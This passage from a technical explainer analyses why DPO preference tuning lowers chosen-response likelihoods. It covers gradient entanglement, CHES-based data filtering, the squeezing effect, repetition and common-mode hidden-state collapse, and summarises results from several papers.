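where $C$ is the learning rate times the weight on the pair. Subtracting the second change from the first gives $C\,\|g_c-g_r\|^2$, which is never negative, so to this approximation each step widens the gap or leaves it unchanged. What happens to either response alone depends on the product $g_c\cdot g_r$, which is large when the same parameter changes raise both. Yuan and colleagues call this dependence gradient entanglement.

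| Size of $g_c\cdot g_r$ | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Below both $\lVert g_c\rVert^2$ and $\lVert g_r\rVert^2$ | Rises | Falls |
| Between a smaller $\lVert g_c\rVert^2$ and a larger $\lVert g_r\rVert^2$ | Falls | Falls further |
| Between a smaller $\lVert g_r\rVert^2$ and a larger $\lVert g_c\rVert^2$ | Rises further | Rises |

In the three-token example, with gradients taken over the hidden state alone, the product starts at −0.21, below the $\|g_c\|^2$ of 0.13, so the probability of "No" rises. At (1, −1), the product is 1.88, above the $\|g_c\|^2$ of 1.19, so the probability of "No" falls.

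Yuan and colleagues often found a larger gradient for the rejected response than for the chosen one, which explains why both log-probabilities so commonly fall. But when the researchers trained two models with DPO on the TL;DR summaries, both log-probabilities trended downwards in Llama-3 8B and upwards in Mistral 7B, especially late in the run. So a rising chosen log-probability doesn't prove that a run is going well either. If the training is meant to suppress dangerous answers, a run in which both log-probabilities rise has made those answers more likely.

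Shared wording is one source of entanglement. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short posts. When the two responses were "Positive." and "Negative.", the chosen log-probability rose. When both continued with the same words, as in "Positive sentiment based on my judgement", it fell, and a longer shared ending made it fall further. The token-level gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost the same.

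Their analysis of a simplified model shows the same pattern. The chosen response gains probability at the word that differs and loses it on the shared words that follow. Its total log-probability can therefore fall even though the model has become more likely to choose the right label, and an engineer who logs only the sum over all tokens can't see that improvement.

The condition doesn't always predict correctly, though. In the GPT-2 runs with shared endings, the measured gradients satisfied the condition for the chosen log-probability to rise, but it fell. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the approximation, which assumes very small steps, is too inaccurate in these runs.

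### When the fall is expected

Whether the average chosen log-probability ought to rise depends on where the chosen responses came from. Let $D$ be the distribution that produced them. The average change since the start of training is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}\big[\ell(y)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,\pi).$$

The curve rises only if the trained model is closer than the reference model to $D$, the source of the chosen responses. But in the usual recipe, the reference model has just had supervised fine-tuning on those responses. If that worked well, $D$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ nearly coincide, and the first term is close to zero. That leaves minus the forward KL. Since a KL divergence can't be negative, any change in the model's distribution then lowers the average. Rafailov and colleagues use this argument to address concerns about falling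 likelihoods in their study of over-optimization.

The average chosen log-probability can fall even as the model improves. Suppose the reference model gives a concise answer and a rambling one a probability of 0.5 each, and the two appear equally often as chosen responses in the data because each was preferred to a worse response. Training raises the concise answer to 0.9 and cuts the rambling one to 0.1, which most readers would consider an improvement. The concise answer's log-probability rises by 0.59 nats and the rambling one's falls by 1.61, so the average falls by 0.51 nats.

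Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates also rose and then declined as the chosen log-probability fell. They conclude from this that some fall is necessary for improvement in the standard pipeline, but their argument doesn't show how large a fall is safe.

When a stronger model or a human expert wrote the chosen responses, the chosen log-probability has room to rise. Yuan and colleagues cite mathematics, coding and distillation from stronger models as cases where the chosen answers are close to ideal and their probability should at least not drop. A steady fall is more worrying in such a run than in one whose reference model already produces responses like the chosen ones.

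### The best likelihood is in the middle

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of how chosen likelihood relates to quality, reported in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained two instruction-tuned Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and on a private set of more than 100,000 examples that included multilingual conversation, code, safety and tool use. They compared DPO, IPO and a hinge loss with an extra term that supports the chosen likelihood, testing each at six settings of its main coefficient and training for at most one epoch.

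During training, they recorded the average log-probability per token of held-out chosen and rejected responses. To measure quality, they had the model answer 433 varied prompts and used a closed-source reward model to compare its answers with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and four other models. They computed each win probability by applying $\sigma$, the same function as in the DPO loss, to the difference between the two answers' reward scores.

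Win probability was highest at middling likelihoods. The checkpoints with the highest chosen likelihood and lowest rejected likelihood were not the best. Some runs with very wide gaps between the two got worse, especially under DPO and IPO after 1,000 steps, about halfway through the UltraFeedback epoch. For both model sizes, a curve with a single bend fitted the relationship between chosen likelihood and win probability with about a quarter less error than a straight line. The pattern held when Shi and colleagues changed the competing model.

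The curve has one more free parameter than the line, so some of its improvement in fit is automatic. Checkpoints from the same run are also not independent observations. In many runs the likelihood falls steadily during training, so these data can't fully separate the effect of low likelihood from that of long training. The quality measure also relies on a single reward model. Still, the result matches the rise and fall that Rafailov and colleagues found with other models, another dataset and GPT-4 as the judge.

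Shi and colleagues use diversity to explain why a middle value of the chosen log-probability works best. As the chosen responses lose some probability, the model's answers become more varied, which at first helps on unfamiliar prompts. If the fall continues, irrelevant tokens begin to dominate. To detect that turning point, Shi and colleagues propose measuring the entropy of the next-token distribution and the total probability of its top ten tokens.

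The optimum also depends on the task. On two sets of factual questions, NaturalQuestionsOpen and TriviaQA, models with a higher chosen likelihood gave more accurate answers, whether graded by a word-matching formula or by GPT-4o. A checkpoint picked for its win probability on open-ended prompts may therefore recall facts less well than an earlier one.

### Losses that hold the chosen likelihood up

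Several methods try to prevent the fall. The simplest adds an SFT term to the loss, which rewards the model for giving the chosen responses a high probability. Shi and colleagues list Llama 3.1 and NVIDIA's Nemotron among the models trained this way. In the gradient condition, this term increases the weight on the chosen gradient but not on the rejected one, which makes it easier for the chosen log-probability to rise. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, DPO-Positive adds a penalty to the DPO loss only when the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model. In their tests on Mistral 7B, the chosen log-probability rose consistently under DPO-Positive and three other losses that explicitly support the chosen response.

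Shi and colleagues ran DPO at three values of beta with four weights on the SFT term, and found that a higher chosen likelihood did not reliably mean a better model. In runs where the SFT term hardly changed the chosen likelihood, it also hardly changed the win probability. In other runs it raised the likelihood, which could then end up above the best range instead of below it.

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor slightly below one. In plain DPO, lowering both log-probabilities by 100 nats leaves the margin unchanged. With a factor of 0.95 and a beta of 0.1, the same fall reduces the margin in the loss by 0.5, so the loss now penalizes a joint decline. However, the change also reduces the ordinary margin and preference accuracy, and both fall further as the factor shrinks.

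With the factor at 0.95, the trained model's perplexity on held-out chosen responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so the model assigned a typical chosen token about four times the probability that the DPO model did. The same factor did not improve scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o rates answers to multi-turn questions from 1 to 10. Llama 3 8B scored 6.44, compared with 6.51 with DPO, and Qwen 2 7B scored 6.88 with either method. A factor of 0.9 raised Llama's score but lowered Qwen's, and a factor of 0.5 lowered both.

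Yang and colleagues also report that DPO-Shift beat DPO in direct comparisons when the factor was close to one. But the judge saw the dataset's reference answer and scored closeness to it as well as general quality, which favors any method that raises the probability of such answers. They found that Llama 3 8B soon produced unreadable text at a factor of 1.05, which pushes the rejected response down harder than DPO does.

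*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) derives a more recent variant, SquaredPO, by replacing the KL penalty in the original objective with a different measure of distance. In effect, each response gets its own beta, equal to the usual beta times $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$. If a chosen response becomes half as likely as it was under the reference model, its beta doubles. If its log-probability falls 3 nats below the reference model's, its implicit reward falls by 3 times beta under DPO and by about 60 times beta under SquaredPO.

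One study trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the TL;DR data for four epochs, much longer than usual, and used GPT-4 to compare its summaries with those of the original model. With DPO, the chosen log-probability fell further in every epoch, and the tuned model's win rate was 51.8 percent after one epoch, 45.0 after two and 34.7 after four. With SquaredPO, the log-probability fell much less, and the win rates after one, two and four epochs were 50.8, 50.6 and 51.0 percent.

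SquaredPO prevented the decline, but it never did much better than the starting model. After one epoch, the usual length of a run, DPO was slightly ahead of SquaredPO on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. Pipano and colleagues had not tuned the settings for their own loss, so a tuned version might do better. The experiment supports SquaredPO as protection against training too long. It does not show that the chosen likelihood caused the difference in quality, because changing the loss also changed how far the model moved in other ways.

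These losses all change how the curve should be interpreted. Plain DPO does not fix the level of the chosen log-probability, so a change in that level is informative about side effects. An SFT term makes the level part of the training target, so it can stay steady on the training responses while other good answers lose probability. Computing the curve on held-out chosen responses reduces this problem, because the SFT term doesn't train on them directly. An average chosen reward that stays well below zero is more informative under DPO-Positive, because it means the preference term is outweighing a penalty meant to prevent this.

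### Level, speed and gap

In plain DPO, the direction of the chosen log-probability curve is of little use for telling whether a run is degenerating. In Pipano and colleagues' experiment, 99.63 percent of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three, at both good and bad checkpoints. With SquaredPO, the figure was 4.21 percent.

The level of the chosen log-probability is more useful than the fact that it is falling, if the engineer has something to compare it with. Rafailov and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both found a range in which quality was highest, but neither study gives a threshold that would apply to another model or dataset. As with a KL limit, a team can use the best checkpoint of an earlier run with the same recipe as a reference, and a level well past that reference is a reason to look closer. The comparison is no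 longer valid if the team changes the loss or the source of the chosen responses.

The case for treating a fast fall as a warning is weaker, because none of these experiments tested whether a faster fall predicts worse answers. In the single-token runs, probabilities swung widely within 5 to 25 steps whether or not the outcome was harmful, and a higher learning rate can steepen the curve without changing where it ends. A sudden drop may still point to a separate problem, such as a bad batch or an unstable optimizer.

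DPO widens the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities in good and bad runs alike, so the gap alone can't show whether a falling chosen log-probability is a warning. Plotting both curves still helps, because it shows how much of their movement separated the pair. If the chosen response's log-probability falls by 100 nats and the rejected one's by 110, the gap widens by only 10, and the probability that both have lost has moved to text outside the pair.

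Neither curve shows what that text is. The fall in the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03 would have set off almost any alarm, but checking the model's most likely tokens would have shown that it was still answering yes. In practice, the chosen log-probability is useful for deciding when to generate answers and read them.

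## Can the training pairs reveal the risk before the run starts?

When the two responses in a pair produce similar hidden states, training on that pair tends to lower the probability of both. An engineer can find these pairs before the run by passing the data through the starting model once and comparing the hidden states. The comparison ranks pairs by how much they are likely to lower the chosen response's probability, but it does not show whether that drop will do harm.

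### The CHES score

The model computes a hidden state at each position in an answer. A DPO step makes the rejected tokens less likely where they occur, and the change carries over to positions with similar hidden states, including positions in the chosen response. Carry-over also helps the chosen response, because raising the probability of one of its tokens tends to raise the probability of others at positions with similar states.

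Razin and colleagues set these two effects against each other in the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $S_c$ be the sum of the hidden states over all positions in the chosen response, and $S_r$ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = S_c\cdot S_r - \|S_c\|^2.$$

The product $S_c\cdot S_r$ represents how much the rejected response pushes the chosen log-probability down, and it is large when the hidden states of the two responses point the same way. The squared length of $S_c$ represents how much the chosen response's own tokens push that log-probability up. A higher score therefore predicts a larger fall in the chosen log-probability.

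Suppose the chosen response's hidden states sum to (2, 0). If the rejected response's states sum to (3, 1), the dot product of the two sums is 6 and the squared length of the chosen sum is 4, so the score is 6 − 4 = 2. If the rejected response's states sum to (−1, 2) instead, the score is −2 − 4 = −6. The pair with the score of 2 carries the greater risk.

The formula closely resembles the gradient condition that Yuan and colleagues derived, under which the chosen response loses probability when $g_c\cdot g_r$ exceeds $\|g_c\|^2$. If we take the gradients with respect to the output vectors alone, both quantities become weighted sums of products between hidden states, with weights from −2 to 2. The CHES score sets every weight to one, which avoids computing gradients. This simplification is crude, because Razin and colleagues found that on average just over 69 percent of the weights were positive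 across three models and two datasets, so a substantial minority were negative. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the score works.

### The percentile test

To test the score, Razin and colleagues drew 5,000 pairs at random from UltraFeedback and ranked them by CHES. They took 512 pairs from the bottom of the ranking, 512 from the top, and 512 around each of the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset with DPO for one epoch (16 updates at a batch size of 32) and repeated every run three times.

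The higher a subset's CHES percentile, the more the log-probability of its chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring subsets it rose. Razin and colleagues found similar results with IPO in place of DPO and with AlpacaFarm, a dataset of human preferences. The models had 1 to 8 billion parameters.

Two simpler measures of similarity failed the same test. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier researchers had linked to displacement. The other was the inner product of the two responses' last hidden states. When Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs by either measure, the chosen log-probability rose in almost every subset and fell only slightly in the others. Two responses can therefore share most of their wording without being a high-risk pair.

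The plain score also depends on length. With Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99 percent of the products between hidden states were positive, so a longer rejected response adds mostly positive terms to the score. If every hidden state were the same unit vector, a chosen response of $n$ tokens and a rejected response of $m$ tokens would score $n(m-n)$. A 200-token chosen response paired with a 400-token rejected one would score 40,000, and swapping the two would give −80,000, even though the hidden states are identical.

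A length-normalized version uses the average hidden state of each response instead of the sum, and gives zero in both cases. The percentile test used the plain score and did not compare it with a ranking by length alone, so length differences may explain part of the score's success.

### Teaching a model to refuse

A refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues shows the effect of training on a dataset full of similar pairs. They wanted to make two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. They took 435 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, used 85 percent of them for training, and had each model write two answers to every prompt. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both answers had the same label, a reward model picked the better one.

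Both models already refused most of these requests, so the chosen and rejected responses were both refusals for more than 70 percent of the prompts. In one pair, both responses refused to write an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme, with only slightly different wording.

After one epoch of DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The Llama model wrote the pyramid-scheme email when asked again. The training data contained nothing meant to make the models more helpful, so a trade of safety for helpfulness does not explain the change. As in the earlier experiment with "No" and "Never", lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the probability of the other, and the lost probability went to compliant answers.

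Razin and colleagues then tried three remedies: training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, adding an SFT term to the loss, and replacing the data with pairs of human-labeled answers from other models in which a refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. The table gives the average change in the log-probability of the chosen answers on the training data.

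| Training | Gemma-2B-IT (nats) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (nats) | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO on the 5% with the lowest scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labeled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Filtering worked even though the chosen log-probability still fell by tens of nats. The lost probability presumably went to other refusals. The filtered run was better at refusing than the run with the SFT term, but an engineer who judged them by the chosen log-probability would have ranked it well below the other.

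Five percent of the training set is about 18 pairs, fewer than one batch, while the other runs used the full set of about 370. Less training could explain why the filtered models did not lose refusals, but not why their refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15 percent of the pairs gave similar results. With more than that, refusal rates dropped again, so the filtering worked only when it discarded at least 85 percent of the data.

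A person would have picked out most of the high-scoring pairs without the score. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each, and training on either same-label group alone also reduced refusals. If an engineer already has these labels, counting same-label pairs is simpler than computing hidden states. The score is more useful for data without an obvious label to count.

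### Filters on general preference data

Razin and colleagues left open whether filtering by CHES would help with ordinary instruction following. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3-8B with UltraFeedback and found that filtering did not help. They measured win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Pairs kept | Win rate corrected for length | Raw win rate |
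|---|---|---|
| All | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| 90% with the lowest CHES scores | 8.1% | 13.9% |
| 50% with the lowest CHES scores | 6.2% | 11.9% |

The raw win rate for plain DPO had a standard error of 1.3 points, so the loss from dropping a tenth of the pairs could be noise. The loss from dropping half is less likely to be noise, but halving the data also halves the number of updates. The plain DPO model came from Meng and colleagues' public release, so other settings may have differed too. Pang and colleagues also describe using the plain CHES score, not the length-normalized version that worked for refusals.

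Still, the result fits the idea that displacement is often harmless on general data, where many answers are acceptable. Three losses designed to prevent displacement, including DPO-Positive and DPO with an SFT term, did worse than the CHES filter in the same comparison.

Other filters use the difference in quality between the two responses. Pang and colleagues split UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two responses' ratings, which another language model had assigned. They trained on 5,000 pairs from each group, and models trained on wide-gap pairs won more often than those trained on narrow-gap pairs.

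However, Pang and colleagues got a higher length-corrected win rate, 14.4 percent, by using the narrow pairs than by discarding them. They trained on the wider-gap pairs with DPO, then did supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses from the roughly 7,400 narrowest pairs. The gain did not extend to Arena-Hard, another benchmark with a model as judge, where this method scored 16.6 percent and plain DPO scored 20.4 percent.

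Setting the minimum rating gap too high can also hurt performance. *COIG-P* (2025), which introduced a large Chinese preference dataset, tested a range of minimum gaps with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. The model's benchmark score generally rose until the minimum gap reached 2.0, then gradually declined.

A small quality gap and similar hidden states are different properties. When Pang and colleagues measured the distance between the responses in each pair with a separate embedding model, responses with wider rating gaps tended to be closer together. They suspect a weakness in the embedding model explains this, but the result is still a reason not to substitute one measure for the other.

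### The source and quality of the answers

The risk also depends on who wrote the answers. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems with four combinations of answer sources. For the model's own answers, they sampled eight per problem, had GPT-4 pick the best and the worst, and dropped problems whose answers were all good or all bad. For outside answers, they used the dataset's solutions as chosen responses and answers from a weaker model, Qwen1.5-7B, as rejected ones. The table shows the share of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks, averaged over two test sets.

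| Chosen response | Rejected response | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | No preference tuning | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Model's own | Model's own | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Outside | Model's own | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Model's own | Outside | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Outside | Outside | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Pairs made entirely from the model's own answers gave the best result at both sizes, and the rejected log-probability fell most slowly in those runs. When the rejected responses came from other sources, the 13-billion-parameter model ended up worse than before training. The larger model was much less sensitive to the source of the responses, and its second-best result came from pairs written entirely by others. The common practice of pairing a correct reference solution with the model's own wrong answer had almost no benefit at either size.

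This seems to conflict with the refusal experiment, in which pairs made from the models' own answers caused the damage and pairs from other models were safe. The likely explanation is how much the two answers in each pair differed. Yan and colleagues picked the best and worst of eight answers, while Razin and colleagues had only two answers per prompt, usually both refusals. Sampling from the model being tuned keeps the data close to what it writes, but produces near-duplicates when the model answers a prompt the same way nearly every time.

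Higher-quality chosen responses also help, though the measured effect is modest. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) started from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and the UltraFeedback dataset. They sampled several responses from the starting model and replaced the chosen responses with the samples that a reward model ranked best. The resulting model won 52.7 percent of comparisons with one trained on the original data. A second round, with fresh samples from the improved model, raised that win rate to 58.6 percent. The second-round model had also trained for longer, so better data may not account for the whole gain.

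### What one pass over the data can rule out

A forward pass can rule out the obvious problem of a dataset dominated by near-duplicate pairs, like the paired refusals. The engineer scores a sample, sorts it by the length-normalized score and reads the top pairs. If the two responses in each of those pairs clearly differ, the dataset probably doesn't contain many near-duplicates.

Scoring a sample of the pairs is enough for this, and scoring all of them can be slow. Pang and colleagues needed 50 minutes on eight H100 processors to score about 60,000 pairs, longer than the 40 minutes it took to train on them. At that rate, 5,000 pairs would take about four minutes. The scores depend on the model's hidden states, so changing the starting model means scoring the pairs again.

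The ranking has no threshold for danger. A rule that removes a fixed share of pairs will remove that share even from a harmless dataset. The same is true of a filter in *P²-DPO* (2026), which keeps the pairs whose difference in log-probability under the reference model falls in the central 95 percent. That filter adds little computation, because DPO needs those log-probabilities anyway, but it does not measure the risk of displacement.

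A low CHES score doesn't guarantee that the chosen response will keep its probability, either. Any pair of one-token answers scores exactly zero, because both answers share the hidden state that follows the prompt. The pairs "No" over "Never" and "Yes" over "No" therefore get the same score, but when Razin and colleagues trained on them, the probability moved to very different tokens. CHES leaves out the tokens' output vectors, which determined where the probability went.

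Pairs can also affect one another during training. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, but one step on a whole dataset made many of the chosen responses less likely. They attribute this to similarities in meaning between responses to different prompts, which a score computed separately for each pair can't capture.

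A short pilot run can test for some of these effects. Training a copy of the model on the 512 highest-scoring pairs takes 16 updates at a batch size of 32. The engineer can compare the copy's answers with those of the starting model. If the copy still refuses what it should and answers as well as before, the most suspicious pairs are probably harmless on their own. A bad result would justify filtering the data or sampling more varied answers before the full run.

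## Where does the lost probability go, and when does the model start repeating itself?

When both responses in a preference pair lose probability, other text must gain it. In ordinary DPO runs, much of it goes to tokens that were already the model's top predictions. Under some other losses, a token that was once extremely unlikely becomes dominant, and the model writes it repeatedly.

### The squeezing effect

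In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) explained why probability moves towards the top predictions. When training lowers the probability of a token that is already unlikely, the most likely token gains probability and almost all the others lose it. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

Their analysis keeps the hidden state fixed and trains only the output vectors. Let $p_i$ be the probability of token $i$ and $z_i$ its score. One step that pushes down token $y$ changes the scores as follows:

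$$z_y \to z_y - s\,(1-p_y), \qquad z_i \to z_i + s\,p_i \ \text{ for every other token.}$$

The step size $s$ is the learning rate times the squared length of the hidden state. When a step pushes a token down, that token's score falls. The scores of the other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of them gains the most. The table shows a step with $s = 5$ that pushes down token D.

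| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +3.00 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.30 | +1.50 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.09 | +0.45 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.01 | −4.95 | 0.000005 |

A's probability rose by 0.29, but D's was only 0.01 to begin with, so nearly all of the increase came from B and C. Their probabilities fell even though their scores rose, because A's score rose more and the probabilities must sum to one.

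A step of 5 exaggerates the effect, but small steps work in the same direction. For a very small step, a token other than the pushed one gains probability only if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_y.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.45, and only A exceeds it. This threshold is higher when the distribution is more peaked, because the sum of squares is larger, and when the pushed token is less likely. If all tokens start out equally likely, the threshold is zero and all the other tokens gain equally.

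Pushing down a likely token does less damage elsewhere. If the same step pushes down A instead of D, A falls to 0.05, B rises to 0.85 and C stays at 0.09. Rejected responses from other sources often contain tokens that the model being trained considers unlikely, so they should cause more squeezing than the model's own responses. This fits the experiment by Yan and colleagues in which outside rejected responses left a 13-billion-parameter model worse than before training. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) likewise attributes squeezing in vision-language models to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already separates well from the chosen ones.

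### Why the chosen response does not cancel it

DPO also pushes up the probability of the chosen response, and at some positions this cancels the squeezing. If the chosen and rejected tokens follow exactly the same text, the combined update adds $s$ to the chosen token's score, subtracts $s$ from the rejected token's score and leaves all other scores unchanged. The probabilities of the other tokens then stay in the same ratios to one another.

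After the first word where the two responses differ, their tokens follow different text, so the upward and downward pushes no longer cancel exactly. In the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren tested this with a toy model that has a vocabulary of 16 tokens and predicts each token from the one before it. Training the model to imitate random sequences made its predictions flatter. Training it on pairs of equal-length sequences, with one pushed up and the other pushed down equally hard, made them more peaked. The test used random text and fixed hidden states, unlike a real run, so it shows only that squeezing can build up despite the upward push.

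### Tracking the top predictions

Ren and Sutherland also looked for squeezing in real DPO runs. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs and tracked many kinds of response to 500 of the prompts, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected responses, answers to other questions, and scrambled words. Every kind of response they tracked lost probability over the DPO run.

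To find out where the lost probability had gone, the researchers took the model's most likely next token at every position in each chosen response and added up the log-probabilities of those tokens. The average sum rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses themselves by less, from −130 to −90.

This sum measures how peaked the model's predictions are. It is not the log-probability of anything the model would write, because each prediction is conditioned on the dataset's words rather than the model's own. An engineer can compute it in the same pass that scores the chosen responses, with almost no extra computation.

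Later measurements agree. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogues. The log-probability of the top predictions rose by 5.9 nats. It fell by 11.9 nats for the chosen responses, 26.4 for the rejected responses, and 27.6 for unrelated responses. The unrelated responses therefore lost slightly more than the rejected ones, which training was meant to suppress.

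Mouiche and Bahi then changed the loss to weaken the downward push on a rejected response once its tokens became very unlikely. In their main version, the rejected term has half its usual weight when the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.10, and less below that. With this change, the chosen responses gained 1.2 nats and unrelated ones lost only 1.4. The gap between chosen and rejected responses still widened, by 8.5 nats instead of 14.5. The result supports Ren and Sutherland's account, although the change also keeps the upward push on the chosen response strong for longer, which may explain part of the gain.

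A geometric mean of 0.10 corresponds to a rejected log-probability of −2.3 nats per token, which an engineer can calculate by dividing the logged log-probability by the response's length in tokens. This value is at best a rough guide to when squeezing becomes a risk, since Mouiche and Bahi found that the right threshold varied with the model and the dataset.

More peaked predictions aren't always worse. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern in three small code models. They note that when the task is to write faster programs, the model's most likely program may be better than the chosen one. In that case, squeezing probability toward the most likely program helps.

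### From peaked predictions to repeated text

Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing makes repetition more likely, because a model with very peaked predictions repeats phrases more easily. Their evidence is thin, consisting of two degenerate answers from DPO-trained models. One repeatedly thanks the user for "using me", and the other asks a long string of questions that begin "What if it makes you".

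As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland also tried running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones would be less unlikely. This slowed the rise in the probability of the top predictions in a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. After four epochs of DPO, the model's answers beat those of the ordinary pipeline in 69 percent of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60 percent of those judged by Claude 3 Haiku. They report that degenerate answers were also less common, but they give no counts and excluded such answers from the win rates. When Mouiche and Bahi tried the same remedy on their smaller model, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell as far as it did without it.

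The suggested link has a plausible mechanism. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) explains that each repeat makes another one more likely. Once the repeated continuation is the most likely one, a model that always picks its top token can't leave the loop. Squeezing could push a model past that point sooner.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) measured repetition directly while running up to six rounds of DPO on a model trained to describe another model's internal states in words. The descriptions became more accurate with each round, but repetition within them also grew. The researchers therefore chose the checkpoint by its validation score instead of taking the last one. They did not test whether squeezing caused the repetition.

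DPO also does not always increase repetition. In *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, DPO reduced it. After training on examples that repeated text four times, repetition rates on three test sets were between 2 and 4 percent. A dataset whose rejected responses are repetitive trains the model not to repeat itself, so the effect of DPO depends on the content of the pairs.

### A shift that all responses share

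A more severe failure starts in the hidden states. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, found that preference tuning moves the final hidden state by nearly the same vector at every position in both chosen and rejected responses. They call this vector the common-mode offset.

To measure it, they run the tuned model and the starting model on the same text and subtract one hidden state from the other at each position $t$:

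$$h_t - h_t^{\text{base}} = \bar b + r_t.$$

The offset $\bar b$ is the average difference over all positions in a set of rejected responses (usually 80). The remainder $r_t$ varies from position to position.

The norm of the offset, $\|\bar b\|$, is its length. The offset's projection on the vocabulary, $W\bar b$, where $W$ contains all the output vectors, is the amount it adds to each token's score. A long offset can be harmless if it adds nearly the same amount to every score, because equal additions cancel when the model computes probabilities. It is dangerous when it raises one token's score far above the rest. That token can then absorb most of the probability that the others have lost, a state that Li and colleagues call a vocabulary well.

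The offset can grow because it lowers the probabilities of both responses almost equally. Li and colleagues added the offset from a collapsed run to the hidden states of the original Llama-2-7B. The log-probability per token fell by 14.5 nats for chosen responses and by 15.2 for rejected ones. These falls ruin the model's predictions, but the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. The average gap changed by only 0.7 nats per token.

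### Collapse in 14 of 17 base models

The strongest collapse results in *ECHO* come from an unusual loss, not from DPO. For a single pair, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\bar\ell(y_c) - \bar\ell(y_r)]\big),$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. This is SimPO without its target margin, and with a beta of 0.12 where SimPO's is usually 2 or more. Most of the runs also used ranked lists of four responses instead of pairs. The 5,383 lists describe driving decisions, ranked by how serious their physical consequences would be.

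Li and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B with an adapter (a small set of added weights, trained while the original weights stay fixed) for 504 steps, or three passes over the lists. The model then ranked the best response first in 99.5 percent of unseen lists, but 96 percent of its sampled answers were degenerate. A single token, "textt", had gained 89 percent of the probability that other tokens had lost.

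They repeated the training on 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and 14 collapsed. Six collapsed within the original 504 steps, three more when training ran three times as long, and another five when it ran six times as long. Twelve of the 14 formed a well on a single token. The other two, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B, cycled through forms of the words "collision" and "crash".

Not all 14 collapsed models had visibly broken down. Li and colleagues count a run as collapsed if one token takes most of the lost probability or if most samples degenerate. Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B met only the first condition, with fewer than a quarter of their samples degenerate. Of the three models that did not collapse, Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-2B were trained only up to three times the budget. Llama-3.2-3B is the clearest exception, since it stayed nearly as fluent as before at six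 times the budget.

### Testing whether the offset is the cause

An offset that points at the well token might be a by-product of collapse. Li and colleagues therefore manipulated it in four ways.

- *Keeping only the offset.* They added $\bar b$ to the starting model's hidden states without the remainder $r_t$. The well token became the top prediction at nearly every position in the rejected responses. Adding only $r_t$ rarely had this effect.
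- *Transplanting it.* They added the offset to the hidden states of an untrained base model while it was writing. The well token dominated the answers to every held-out prompt. Random vectors of the same length produced no well.
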